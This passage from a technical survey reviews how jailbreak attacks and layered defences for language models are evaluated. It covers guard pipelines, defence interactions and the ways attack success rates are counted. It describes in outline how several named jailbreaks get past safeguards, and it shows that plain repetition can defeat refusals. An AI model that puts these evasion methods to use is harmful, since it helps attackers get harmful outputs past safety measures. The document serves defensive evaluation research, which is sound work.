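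Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with an older rule that calls two defences compatible only if they act at different stages. They used eight pairs with published results and 30 new pairs, which they tested on Fashion MNIST and on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. A new pair counted as conflicting if either defence did worse than it had alone on either dataset. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a method identifies correctly:

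| Pairs | Method | Compatible pairs identified | Conflicting pairs identified | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 published | Older rule | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| 8 published | Def\Con | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| 30 new | Older rule | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |
| 30 new | Def\Con | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |

Adjusting the defences' settings removed one of the conflicts that Def\Con had missed, which raised its balanced accuracy on the new pairs to 86%. The older rule is a weak comparison, because calling every pair compatible would score 50%.

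The 90% balanced accuracy is weaker evidence for Def\Con than it appears. Duddu and colleagues refined the procedure using earlier findings, and six of the eight published pairs come from Szyller and Asokan. For one of these pairs, Def\Con correctly predicted that a watermark would conflict with adversarial training, but it predicted that the watermark would stop working. In the experiment, the watermark survived and robust accuracy fell. Another correct prediction depends on treating two methods that rewrite the training data as making only local changes, although the paper elsewhere classes such methods as changing all the data. Under that classification, Def\Con would get the pair wrong and its balanced accuracy would be 80%.

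The new pairs are a fairer test, but all five conflicts that Def\Con caught are between a watermark that uses a backdoor and a later defence that removes backdoors. In one of these pairs, the watermark's accuracy and the attacker's success rate on Fashion MNIST were both 10.18%, because the watermark and the simulated attack used the same sort of backdoor. The owner wants that figure to be high and the defender wants it to be low, so the two defences could hardly have been compatible.

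Def\Con missed the conflicts that had other causes. Pruning an adversarially trained model cut its robust accuracy from 77% to 46% on Fashion MNIST and from 37% to zero on UTKFace. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the model used some of the same parameters to resist evasion and store the backdoor, which would be a conflict over capacity. Dataset inference also stopped working on a model trained to treat men and women equally, probably because that training had moved the decision boundary.

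Def\Con predicts a conflict whenever both defences change the whole model during training, but the experiments left out all ten pairs of this type, so they did not check this part of the procedure. Def\Con can save an evaluator from trying combinations that clearly will not work, but a prediction that two defences are compatible still needs a test.

### When the pairs work but the combination does not

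For larger combinations, Def\Con first looks for a conflict-free order within each stage, then compares defences across stages. It rejects the whole combination if any pair conflicts. Checking pairs saves a lot of work, since ten defences form only 45 pairs but 1,024 possible sets. However, this approach assumes that every conflict shows up in some pair, and Duddu and colleagues accept that larger combinations can introduce new ones.

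Checking defences only in pairs can miss conflicts, because small losses add up. Suppose a developer will accept a loss of up to ten percentage points of accuracy, and three defences each reduce accuracy by four. Any two together stay within the limit with a loss of eight points, but all three exceed it with a loss of 12. Similarly, a model may have enough capacity for any two defences but not for a third. Def\Con leaves accuracy out of its predictions because nobody has a reliable way to predict how defences affect it.

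Duddu and colleagues report results for six combinations of three defences. Def\Con had predicted that all six would work, so the experiment couldn't show whether Def\Con detects a three-way conflict. There may be such a conflict in the combination of adversarial training, a watermark in the model's outputs, and explanations of its decisions. On Fashion MNIST, the error in the explanations was 0.12 with no other defence, 0.22 with adversarial training and 0.11 with the watermark, but 0.96 with both. On UTKFace, however, the error with all three defences was 0.17, below the 0.59 for explanations alone.

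The researchers count this combination as a success. The high figure could be a quirk of the measure or a mistake in the table. Two other combinations in the table have identical results on Fashion MNIST, even though they use different defences. But an evaluator who had checked only pairs would have had no reason to investigate the high figure.

### CASCADE's pipelines for chatbots

Chatbot developers often arrange defences in a pipeline. An input guard reads the user's prompt and may block it, an input modification adds something to the prompt, and an output guard reads the answer before the user sees it. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested such pipelines using 19 attacks and 15 defences. Their procedure has four steps:

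1. Group the attacks by type, run them on six undefended models, and choose the most effective. Attacks of the same type get the same number of attempts, from 5 to 80. This step left five attacks.
2. Measure how much each defence, and each combination within a stage, reduces the quality of answers to ordinary requests. Keep those that do the least damage.
3. Run the five attacks against the remaining defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two older models that are easy to jailbreak, and choose the best options for each stage.
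4. Join these options into pipelines, and measure usefulness, security and delay again.

Luo and Han recommend a different pipeline for each of three priorities. They summarise security by calculating the percentage by which a pipeline reduces each attack's success rate, then averaging over the attacks and the two models. The "best attack" column comes from their full results and gives the highest success rate that any of the five attacks achieved on either model:

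| Priority | Input guards | Input modification | Output guards | Average cut in attack success | Best attack | Change in usefulness | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Security | Prompt Guard, GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Self-reminder | Llama Guard, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97.4% | 7% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Usefulness | Prompt Guard, GPT-OSS-Safeguard | None | Llama Guard, WildGuard | 94.6% | 20% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
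| Low memory | Prompt Guard, WildGuard | None | None | 86.7% | 57% | −9.6% | −0.02 s |

The low-memory pipeline stops three of the attacks almost completely, which makes its weakness against ReNeLLM easy to miss. ReNeLLM uses a language model to rewrite and disguise requests, and it still succeeded on 57% of the harmful goals against GPT-3.5.

The averages can also rank results in the wrong order. Luo and Han tested the pipelines on two newer models with a different set of 200 harmful goals. The usefulness pipeline cut attack success by an average of 92.3% on GPT-5.4 mini and 96.1% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but the best attack then succeeded on 1% of goals for GPT-5.4 mini and 13% for Gemini. GPT-5.4 mini's average was pulled down by an attack that had worked on only 2% of goals without the defence, because cutting that to 0.5% counted as a reduction of just 75%.

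More guards also mean more mistaken refusals. On 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the two larger pipelines wrongly refused 7–8% and the low-memory pipeline 1.2%. The increase in refusals also depends on the guard. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested layered defences against jailbreaks hidden in codes, using five guards and two models that can read images. The added layers cut attack success by 17 to 37 percentage points in all ten pairings of guard and model. With Llama Guard 3, attack success fell by 17 and 21 points on the two models, while refusals rose by at most four points. With WildGuard on one of the models, attack success fell by 34 points, but refusals rose by 38.

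### Do two guards miss the same attacks?

Developers often add a second guard in the hope that it will catch what the first one misses. In Luo and Han's tests, Llama Guard alone cut attack success by 67.0% and WildGuard by 70.8%, so 33.0% and 29.2% of the original success remained. If the guards failed independently, the share remaining with both would be

$$0.330 \times 0.292 \approx 0.096,$$

a cut of about 90%. The measured cut was 83.7%, which left 16.3% of the original success, well over half as much again.

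A formula in Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, shows how to interpret the gap. If two guards miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same prompts, both miss

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. Independent failures have $\rho = 0$. Putting the three averages into the formula gives a $\rho$ of about 0.31, which suggests that the guards tend to fail together.

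But these figures average over five very different attacks, and averaging can create such a correlation. Suppose two guards both stop every prompt from attack A and none from attack B. Each cuts attack success by 50% on average, so the independence calculation predicts a 75% cut for the pair, but together they still cut it by only 50%.

Llama Guard and WildGuard both did badly against SequentialBreak, an attack that places the harmful request among a series of others. On Vicuna, it succeeded on 97% of goals against Llama Guard and 65% against WildGuard. Repeating the independence calculation separately for each attack and model and averaging the results gives a predicted cut of 83.6%, almost exactly the measured figure.

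The close match is partly luck. For SequentialBreak on Vicuna, the calculation predicts a success rate of 63%, but the actual rate against the pair was 56%. For the DSN attack, it predicts 2%, but the actual rate was 7%. A goal also counts as broken if any of several attempts succeeds, so the two guards may have missed different attempts at the same goal, both of which the pair would have blocked. Measuring $\rho$ properly requires both guards' decisions on every prompt.

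Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether seven safeguards on Vicuna and Llama 2 failed on the same requests from a set of 100 harmful ones, using attacks tuned to each safeguard where possible. The results for different safeguards were correlated, but no pair was clearly more correlated than two runs of the same attack on an undefended model, which had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests are more likely than others to succeed, with or without a safeguard, and this alone can make two unrelated safeguards appear to share a weakness.

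They also attacked the complete stack of seven safeguards. Wherever the measurements were precise enough to tell, attacks succeeded more often than predicted from the results for each safeguard alone. The stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. An evaluator who had tested the safeguards only one at a time would have overestimated both the security and the usefulness of the stack.

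### Order and interaction between stages

If either of two guards can block a prompt, their order doesn't affect what gets through, but the order of two input modifications can. Luo and Han tested a self-reminder, which tells the model to answer responsibly, and in-context defence, which shows it examples of refusals. Used separately, they cut attack success by 18.1% and 12.1%, so together they would cut it by about 28% if their effects were independent. The actual cut was 21.9% with the reminder first and 30.5% with the examples first, though putting the examples first also raised the loss of usefulness from 9.7% to 13.9%.

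About two-thirds of the difference in security comes from one attack on one model. The attack, a fixed prompt template confusingly named Adaptive, succeeded on 78% of goals against GPT-3.5 when the reminder came first and on 22% when the examples came first. Against Vicuna, it succeeded almost every time in both orders. The experiment therefore shows that order can matter a great deal, but not that putting the examples first is generally better.

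If order always mattered, ten defences could form nearly ten million different pipelines.

The effect of a defence also depends on what else is in the pipeline. When Luo and Han put the self-reminder in front of Llama Guard and WildGuard, the average cut stayed at 83.7% and the loss of usefulness grew from 7.4% to 9.2%. DSN's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 11% to 2%, but Adaptive's success rate on Vicuna rose from 4% to 10%. This may be because the reminder changes the model's answers, which the output guards judge. In a larger pipeline with two input guards and three output guards, the same reminder raised the average cut from 95.9% to 97.4%.

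However, differences of a few percentage points may be measurement error. Two input guards alone stopped the Adaptive attack every time, but it succeeded on 3% of goals after Luo and Han added output guards, even though adding guards can only block more attacks.

Such interactions are a problem for CASCADE's own method, which picks the best options for each stage and then joins them. Luo and Han acknowledge that this finds the best pipeline overall only if the stages are independent, and that two options that look mediocre alone might work better together. They suggest optimising all the stages jointly, given enough computing power.

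Luo and Han also acknowledge that they chose the five attacks for their success against undefended models, and so may have missed attacks that work against particular defences. They argue that choosing attacks to suit each defence could look like cherry-picking, and that running all 19 attacks against every combination would take too many resources. But a real attacker can adapt to the whole pipeline, and Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work in which attackers defeated a pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence. Luo and Han also tested only single prompts sent directly by the user, so their figures don't cover prompt injection, or an attacker who works towards a harmful request over a long conversation.

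## Varying models, attacks and defences in one matched experiment

In the CASCADE experiments, swapping the order of two defences greatly changed one attack's success on GPT-3.5 but hardly affected it on Vicuna. Such a result applies to a particular combination of model, attack and defence arrangement. To find out which of the three caused a difference, an evaluator has to change one and keep the others the same. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a platform, PromptSecurity, to do this for jailbreaks, and describe it in *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*.

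### What has to match

Hong and colleagues label every result with five things, $\langle M, A, D, S, J \rangle$: the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of prompts and the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. Each of the five includes its settings, so an attack limited to ten queries is a different attack from the same program limited to 200. Two results are comparable only if everything matches except the thing under study. For the baselines, $A$ can be "no attack" and $D$ can be "no defence".

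The main experiment used six hosted models, which the researchers could only query, and five smaller downloadable ones, whose internals they could inspect. Sixteen attacks and five defences need only queries. Four more attacks and four more defences need the internals, so they ran only on the downloadable models. Adding one to each count for the baseline gives

$$6 \times 17 \times 6 \;+\; 5 \times 21 \times 10 = 612 + 1{,}050 = 1{,}662$$

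combinations. With 100 prompts each, that makes 166,200 answers, and three judges labelled them.

To choose the prompts, the researchers tried 300 harmful requests from three public collections on 29 models. They kept the 50 that most often got a harmful answer, which leave room for a defence to lower the success rate, and the 50 that least often did, which leave room for an attack to raise it. This is efficient for comparing methods, but it leaves out the 200 requests in the middle, so the success rates don't estimate how often typical harmful requests would succeed.

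Each attack ran against the defended model, so the experiment avoids DEEPSEC's mistake of replaying old attacks. But the search budgets were small. GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly alters jailbreak templates to find one that works, stopped after ten queries, while Nasr and colleagues allowed their evolutionary search up to 800. The platform also tests only single messages, and the experiment applied one defence at a time.

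### Gain, backfire and suppression

Let $Y_i(a,d)$ be 1 if the model gives a harmful answer to request $i$ under attack $a$ and defence $d$, and 0 if it doesn't. Write $\varnothing$ for no attack or no defence. The attack success rate $s(a,d)$ is the average of $Y_i(a,d)$ over the requests, so even plain requests have one. Three of the measures are then

$$\text{gain}(a,d) = s(a,\varnothing) - s(a,d),$$

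$$\text{backfire}(a,d) = \Pr\big[Y_i(a,\varnothing)=0 \text{ and } Y_i(a,d)=1\big],$$

$$\text{suppression}(a) = \Pr\big[Y_i(\varnothing,\varnothing)=1 \text{ and } Y_i(a,\varnothing)=0\big].$$

Backfire is the share of requests on which adding the defence turns a safe answer into a harmful one. Suppression is the share on which the attack turns a harmful answer into a safe one.

The gain is a net figure. If a defence makes 20 of 100 answers safe and makes 15 others harmful, the gain is five points, the same as for a defence that makes five answers safe and changes no others. Distinguishing between the two defences requires comparing the answers request by request.

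### Attacks that made a model less harmful

Ministral-8B, one of the downloadable models, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests. Under the 16 query-only attacks, that rate averaged 24.8%. The attacks turned a safe answer into a harmful one on 8.7% of requests, but suppressed a harmful answer on 38.9%.

Hong and colleagues attribute this to the model failing to understand the attacks. Several attacks hide the request in computer code, letters drawn with punctuation marks or reversed words, which a small model may be unable to decode. Their evidence is four matched examples. Ministral-8B returned an empty answer in two of them, which fits the explanation, but a different model refused outright in another, which doesn't. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't count how often each response occurred.

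Whatever the cause, 24.8% is a poor measure of Ministral-8B's safety, because an attacker can succeed 55.2% of the time with the plain request and 71.0% of the time with GPTFuzzer. For GPT-5.2, by contrast, the average success rate was higher under attack (4.7%) than for plain requests (0%), and GPTFuzzer reached 41.8%.

The same attacks produced new harmful answers on 20.4% of requests to the hosted models and 21.2% of requests to the downloadable ones, which the researchers describe as similar. But the hosted models had answered 89.7% of the plain requests safely, compared with 64.0% for the downloadable models. The attacks therefore turned about 23% of the hosted models' safe answers into harmful ones, compared with about 33% for the downloadable models.

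The same correction shrinks the difference in suppression. The attacks suppressed harmful answers on 4.2% of requests to the hosted models and 20.3% of requests to the downloadable ones, but those are about 41% and 56% of the harmful answers that could be suppressed. Most of the original gap arises because the downloadable models gave more harmful answers to begin with. Difficulty in decoding the prompts may explain the rest.

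### The attacker's helper

Many jailbreak programs use a second language model, called the helper here, to write their prompts. One of these programs, ABJAttack, recasts a harmful request as a description of a character for the target model to analyse. Hong and colleagues ran it against Qwen3-8B with four different helpers and changed nothing else. It succeeded on 61% of requests with Vicuna as the helper, 44% with GPT-4o mini, 42% with GPT-5.2 and 27% with Qwen3-8B itself.

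Vicuna, a model from 2023, is far less capable than GPT-5.2, but it never refused to help. GPT-4o mini refused 12% of requests and GPT-5.2 refused 14%. Refusals explain only part of Vicuna's lead, because the other two models succeeded on only about 50% of the requests where they cooperated. The three helper models also succeeded on different requests, and an attacker who could pick the best model for each request would succeed on 88%.

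This test covered one attack and one target, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. The result is still a good reason to distrust comparisons between attacks that use different helpers. Rankings of whole categories of attack were also fragile. On the hosted models, attacks that disguise the text led by 2.3 points, but they trailed by 1.7 points when the researchers left out one attack, CodeChameleon.

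### What the defences cost

These are some of the average results, in percentage points. Accuracy comes from 100 harmless multiple-choice questions, and instruction-following from a separate set of 100 harmless tasks.

| Defence | Models | Gain | Backfire | Change in accuracy | Change in instruction-following |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Output filter | Hosted | 23.8 | 1.0 | −60.6 | −54.1 |
| SmoothLLM | Hosted | 3.8 | 6.7 | −2.8 | −9.7 |
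| PrimeGuard | Downloadable | 31.0 | 2.4 | −4.0 | −9.9 |
| GradSafe | Downloadable | 1.3 | 9.5 | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| RPO | Downloadable | −3.2 | 17.7 | −1.8 | −7.2 |

The output filter had the largest gain on the hosted models but reduced accuracy by about 61 points. It is a crude baseline that the researchers wrote themselves. It replaces any answer that contains no refusal phrase, then blocks the remaining answers if they contain words such as "weapon" or "virus". Ordinary answers get through mainly by accident, for instance when they contain "is not", which is on the list of refusal phrases. The result is therefore little evidence of how better output filters would perform. PrimeGuard, which assesses the intent and risk of each request before the model answers, achieved a larger gain on the downloadable models with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

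GradSafe should not be able to backfire, because it detects harmful prompts from the model's gradients and blocks them, and blocking a prompt can't make a safe answer harmful. Yet 9.5% of answers changed from safe to harmful, and 6.6% did so even with no attack. The likely cause is variation between runs, or software that generates answers slightly differently when the defence is on. Some of the backfire recorded for other defences may have the same cause.

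### An average that hides an interaction

An attack and a defence interact if the defence's gain depends on the attack. For one defence and two attacks, the interaction is the difference between the gains:

$$I(a_1,a_2;d) = \big[s(a_1,\varnothing)-s(a_1,d)\big] - \big[s(a_2,\varnothing)-s(a_2,d)\big].$$

If the interaction between attack and defence is zero, the defence lowers both attacks' scores by the same number of points. The interaction between model and defence is calculated the same way, using two models instead of two attacks.

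RPO's protective wording produced the clearest interaction in the experiment. It cut success by 36.2 points for two attacks, GPTFuzzer and IFSJAttack, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. For four others (ReNeLLM, GCG, PersuasiveInContext and ResponseAttack), it raised success by 14.6 to 25.5 points. The interaction between an attack from the first group and one from the second is therefore between

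$$36.2 - (-14.6) = 50.8 \quad\text{and}\quad 36.2 - (-25.5) = 61.7$$

points. The average gain over all 20 attacks was −3.2 points, which describes none of these six. (For the average to come out at −3.2, the other 14 attacks must average a loss of roughly three to five points.)

RPO weakened the two most successful attacks on the undefended downloadable models, cutting GPTFuzzer's success rate from 84.6% to about 48% and IFSJAttack's from 72.2% to about 36%. An attacker who picks the best method would start with those two, so RPO could still be worth combining with a defence that stops the other four attacks, even though it looks slightly harmful on average. The sign of that average is also uncertain, since it was +0.8 under a different judge.

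The size of an interaction measured in percentage points depends partly on the attacks' success rates without the defence. A defence that halves every success rate lowers an 80% rate by 40 points and a 10% rate by five. The interaction is 35 points, although the proportional effect is identical. This can't explain the RPO result, because RPO makes some attacks weaker and others stronger, which a constant proportional effect can't do.

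The low starting points suggest one possible reason for the losses. GCG, which adds a computer-generated string to the request, succeeded only 8.2% of the time on the downloadable models, while the plain requests succeeded 36.0% of the time, so the string mostly hindered the attacker. If RPO's wording disrupts the string, the model may go back to answering the original request.

### Three other large comparisons

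Three other projects have tested jailbreak attacks and defences together, each varying different things. In *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) studied guards that screen prompts, answers or a model's internal activity. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) present the Security Cube framework in *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*. *PandaGuard* (2025) covers the most models, and its experiments used more than three billion tokens.

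| Study | Models | Attacks | Defences | What varies together | What stays fixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 11 | 20 | 9 | Model, attack, defence and judge, where access allows | Prompts and, for most attacks, the helper model |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 | 9 | 13 versions of 9 | Model, attack and defence | Judge |
| Xu and colleagues | 10 | 13 | 5 | Model and attack; defences on two models only | Harmful goals and main judge |
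| *PandaGuard* | 49 | 19 | 12 | Model, attack, defence and judge | Models' output settings |

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten undefended models, then applied the five defences, one at a time, to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Even between these two models, the effect of a defence could differ greatly. The LLM-Adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on both. A self-reminder in the system prompt cut its success rate by 96% on Llama and 16% on Mistral, or about 93 and 15 percentage points. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reminder's effect depends on how well the developers had already trained the model to be safe. They did not test the defences on the other eight models, so the results don't show which of the two is typical.

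Wang and colleagues compared attacks using each one's original settings, except that they limited conversations to 20 turns. This is fair to the attacks' inventors, who presumably chose settings that work, but it means that the attacks differ in budget as well as method. Four of the attacks also used different helper models (Vicuna, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and a Qwen model).

Wang and colleagues come closer to a full grid, with $2 \times 9 \times 13 = 234$ defended combinations. However, the nine attacks don't all measure the same thing. Only three are adaptive, searching for new prompts against each guard, while the other six send every guard the same prompts.

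Wang and colleagues rank SmoothLLM, the character-scrambling defence, last of the 13 versions on Llama 3 because average attack success rose from 23.7% to 30.3%. This ranking depends on one attack, ActorAttack, which spreads a request over a conversation. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 13.0% to 2.0%, but ActorAttack's rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. The defence's gains are 11.0 and −66.6 points, an interaction of 77.6 points. Without ActorAttack, average success falls slightly, from 23.8% to 23.0%, and SmoothLLM is no longer last.

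The paper doesn't explain the jump, which also happened on Vicuna. Scrambled characters might stop a model from recognising harm, but a difference in how the software handled conversations with the defence on could produce the same figures. Every ActorAttack answer that got past SmoothLLM counted as harmful, compared with fewer than a quarter with no defence, so a fault in the test is at least as likely as a real effect.

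Another result suggests how much success rates can vary by chance. A perplexity filter on Vicuna classed every prompt from an attack called TAP as safe, so it should have made no difference, but TAP's success rate rose from 53% without the filter to 83% with it. TAP searches for new prompts each time, and each figure comes from one run on 100 requests. A 20-point drop in TAP's success rate therefore isn't good evidence that a defence works, since the rate differed by 30 points with a filter that blocked nothing.

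### Why the runs multiply

A full grid with $m$ models, $a$ attacks, $d$ defences, $n$ prompts and $r$ repetitions needs

$$N = m \times a \times d \times n \times r$$

answers, counting the baselines among the attacks and defences. Hong and colleagues had $r = 1$ for their main results. Running everything three times would take 498,600 answers. A complete grid for *PandaGuard*'s lists, with baselines, would have $49 \times 20 \times 13 = 12{,}740$ combinations, nearly eight times as many as PromptSecurity's.

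Combining defences costs far more than repeating runs. If Hong and colleagues allowed every pair as well as every single defence, the hosted models would have 16 defence settings instead of six and the downloadable ones 46 instead of ten. That makes 6,462 combinations. Allowing every possible set of defences gives

$$6 \times 17 \times 2^5 + 5 \times 21 \times 2^9 = 57{,}024$$

combinations, or 5.7 million answers at 100 prompts each, before anyone varies the order.

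These totals count final answers, and an attack that searches may need many queries to produce each one. On Llama 3, Xu and colleagues measured an average of 889 tokens per harmful goal for the attack that used the fewest and 444,005 for LLM-Adaptive, which alone used about 60% of the tokens for all 13 attacks. Dropping LLM-Adaptive would save those tokens, but it was the most successful attack on Llama 3, at 97%, and it never succeeded on three of the other models.

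Measuring an interaction also takes more data than measuring a single success rate. With 100 prompts and a true rate near 50%, the standard error of one measured rate is five percentage points. A gain is the difference between two rates, so its standard error is about seven points if the rates vary independently. An interaction involves four rates, so its standard error is ten points under the same assumption. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a single rate would then take four times as many prompts. Using the same prompts in every condition reduces the error, because a request that is easy under one condition is often easy under another, so some of the variation cancels out.

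Hong and colleagues estimate uncertainty by drawing 100 prompts from the original list, with repeats allowed, 10,000 times. For RPO's average gain, this gives a range of −4.3 to −2.1 points. The range reflects variation from the choice of prompts, but not from rerunning the attacks or choosing 20 different attacks.

### Testing only part of the grid

A full grid is what statisticians call a factorial design, an experiment that tests every combination of its factors. A fractional design tests a carefully balanced part of it. Suppose an evaluator wants to study a filter, a reminder and two attacks, A and B. The full design has eight runs. Half of it might look like this, with invented success rates:

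| Filter | Reminder | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Off | Off | B | 60% |
| On | Off | A | 30% |
| Off | On | A | 30% |
| On | On | B | 30% |

The design is balanced. Each defence is on in two runs and off in two, and each attack is used in two runs. Attack B averages 45% and attack A 30%, so B looks 15 points stronger.

Yet the two attacks could be equally effective. Suppose both succeed 60% of the time with no defence and 30% of the time with the filter, the reminder or both. Then the 15 points come entirely from an interaction between the defences, since the second adds nothing to the first. The two explanations predict the same four success rates in this half of the grid, so testing more prompts wouldn't show which is right. The evaluator would have to run some of the missing combinations.

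Larger fractions avoid the worst of this confusion. For nine defences that can each be on or off, a standard design uses 32 of the 512 possible sets and keeps each defence's average effect separate from interactions between pairs, but it does not separate these interactions from one another. Separating all 36 of them takes 128 sets with a standard design of this kind, and the evaluator must still assume that more complicated interactions are negligible. That assumption is often reasonable in manufacturing but riskier in security, because an attacker will look for the unusual combination it leaves out.

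Testing a fraction of the combinations can still be better than testing every defence on only one or two models, which is how researchers usually limit the number of tests. Xu and colleagues tested 130 combinations of defence, attack and model, using two models. They could have spread the same number of tests over all ten models, wherever a defence can run, with two or three attacks for each pairing of defence and model. There would be fewer results per model, but it would be much easier to spot a defence that works only on Llama.

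### Letting early results choose the next run

In adaptive sampling, the evaluator starts with a few prompts in every cell, then uses the rest of the budget in cells where more prompts could change the verdict. Cells in which an attack always fails or always succeeds need few further prompts. This can greatly reduce the amount of testing, because many cells in these studies have success rates close to 0% or 100%.

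A small first round can miss a real weakness. An attack that succeeds on 10% of requests has a 35% chance of failing on all of the first ten. Small rounds also often make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 30%, and the evaluator tries each on ten requests. If the results are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one attack succeeds on six or more. Reporting that attack's early score would overstate the danger, so the final figure should come from new requests.

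Screening attacks on undefended models is particularly risky. GCG had the lowest success rate of all 20 attacks on the undefended downloadable models, so an evaluator who kept only the strongest attacks, as Luo and Han did for CASCADE, would have dropped it first. But the RPO defence raised GCG's success rate by at least 14.6 points. To catch such cases, the first round has to test every attack against every defence, even if each pair gets only a handful of requests.

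## What an attack success rate counts, and who decides

Every cell in a grid of models, attacks and defences holds an attack success rate. That rate depends on how the evaluator counts repeated attempts and on who decides whether an answer is harmful. Either choice can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

### Several rates from the same answers

Suppose an evaluator tries each of five prompt templates once on each of ten harmful goals. One goal succeeds with all five templates. Four others succeed with one template each, a different template for each goal, and the last five never succeed.

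Nine of the 50 attempts succeeded, so the average success rate is 18%. But at least one attempt succeeded for five of the ten goals, so the rate counted by goal is 50%. The best single template succeeded on two of the ten goals, or 20%.

Let $I_{gk}$ be 1 if attempt $k$ at goal $g$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, with $G$ goals and $N$ attempts at each. The first two rates are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{GN}\sum_{g}\sum_{k} I_{gk}, \qquad \text{any of } N = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\max_{k} I_{gk}.$$

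For attacks that come in several variants, Luo and Han also define a rate that counts a goal as broken if any variant succeeds. It has the same form as the second formula, with variants in place of repetitions. An attack with many variants would get more chances, so they fixed the total number of queries and gave such attacks fewer repetitions of each variant.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) list six versions of the attack success rate that researchers use. They found that some papers use "Top-1" for success on any attempt and others for the best single template, so the Top-1 rate in the example above could be 50% or 20%.

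Averaging success over all attempts suits an attacker who gets one try, while counting success on any attempt suits one who can keep trying and can tell when an answer is what they wanted. An attacker can easily judge an insulting poem, but may not be able to check technical instructions.

### Repeating a plain request

If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, one attempt fails with probability $1-p$ and all $N$ fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

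$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

At $p = 2\%$, this is 18% for ten attempts, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100.

Luo and Han measured the effect of repetition by sending 100 plain harmful requests, with no attack technique, to several models. These are the shares of goals that succeeded at least once:

| Attempts per goal | Vicuna | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 58% | 16% | 7% |
| 15 | 83% | 22% | 7% |
| 36 | 94% | 26% | 8% |
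| 80 | 98% | 27% | 11% |

The formula fits these figures badly. A success rate of 16% after five attempts on Llama 3 would imply $p \approx 3.4\%$, and 80 attempts would then succeed on 94% of goals, but the actual figure was 27%. Goals differ in difficulty, so attacks succeed early on the easy ones and have almost no chance on most of the rest. The correct calculation gives each goal its own $p_g$ and averages $1-(1-p_g)^N$ over the goals. The result is never higher than using the average $p$ for every goal would give.

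Attempts may also depend on one another. A model with its randomness switched off should give the same answer every time, so repeating a prompt adds nothing. An attack that adjusts after each failure is more likely to succeed on later attempts.

Unequal numbers of attempts can make a weak attack look strong. TAP, which uses a language model to refine its prompts, succeeded on 75% of goals against Vicuna when allowed 80 attempts. That is 17 points better than sending the plain request five times, but 23 points worse than sending it 80 times. The other three attacks that used a language model to write prompts also did worse on Vicuna than repeating the plain request, although all four did much better than repetition on GPT-4o.

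### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues draw an analogy with medicine. If 65% of patients survive for three years on a new drug and 40% on the old one, a doctor who recommends the new drug is making a claim about future patients. Their argument about attacks has four steps:

1. A claim that one attack is stronger, or one model safer, goes beyond the prompts in the test. The measured rate is an estimate of some underlying probability of success.
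2. That probability depends on the definition of harm, the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack and the counting rule. Unless the researchers state all of these, nobody can tell what the rate estimates.
3. Two rates support a comparison only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Two-year survival on one drug and three-year survival on another don't show which drug is better, however many patients take part.
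4. The test must measure those probabilities accurately. Its goals have to represent the ones in the claim, and its judge has to follow the stated definition of harm.

They argue that many published comparisons fail at the third or fourth step. One example is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how a model picks its words, scored 89%, while GCG scored 31%. But Generation Exploitation produced 392 answers for each goal and chose the most promising, while GCG produced one. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of the 392 succeeded.

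Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of that experiment, drawing 49 answers per goal at each of 49 settings. A single answer succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly every setting, but the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, which makes answers more random. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many goals but raised it from almost zero to a small chance on others. Even a small chance per answer is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

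Chouldechova and colleagues also criticised a study by Chu and colleagues, who tried each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 times per goal but sent the plain requests only once. When Chouldechova's team sent each plain request 50 times to Llama 2 at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. In the earlier study, the best method scored 88% and most scored below 60%, though the two teams used different judges.

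Plain repetition doesn't always reach a success rate as high as 83%. In Luo and Han's tests, 80 plain attempts succeeded on only 9% of goals against Llama 2, while an attack that disguises requests as coding tasks reached 100% within 36 attempts. Luo and Han used a lower temperature than Chu and colleagues, and probably more harmful goals. Chu and colleagues' requests included one about how subscriptions to adult websites work, which few people would expect a chatbot to refuse.

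Such requests are a failure at the fourth step. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests in the "political activities" category, one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category as evidence that jailbreaks defeat OpenAI's ban.

These conditions apply to comparisons. A single confirmed success still proves that a weakness exists, whatever the counting rule.

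### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

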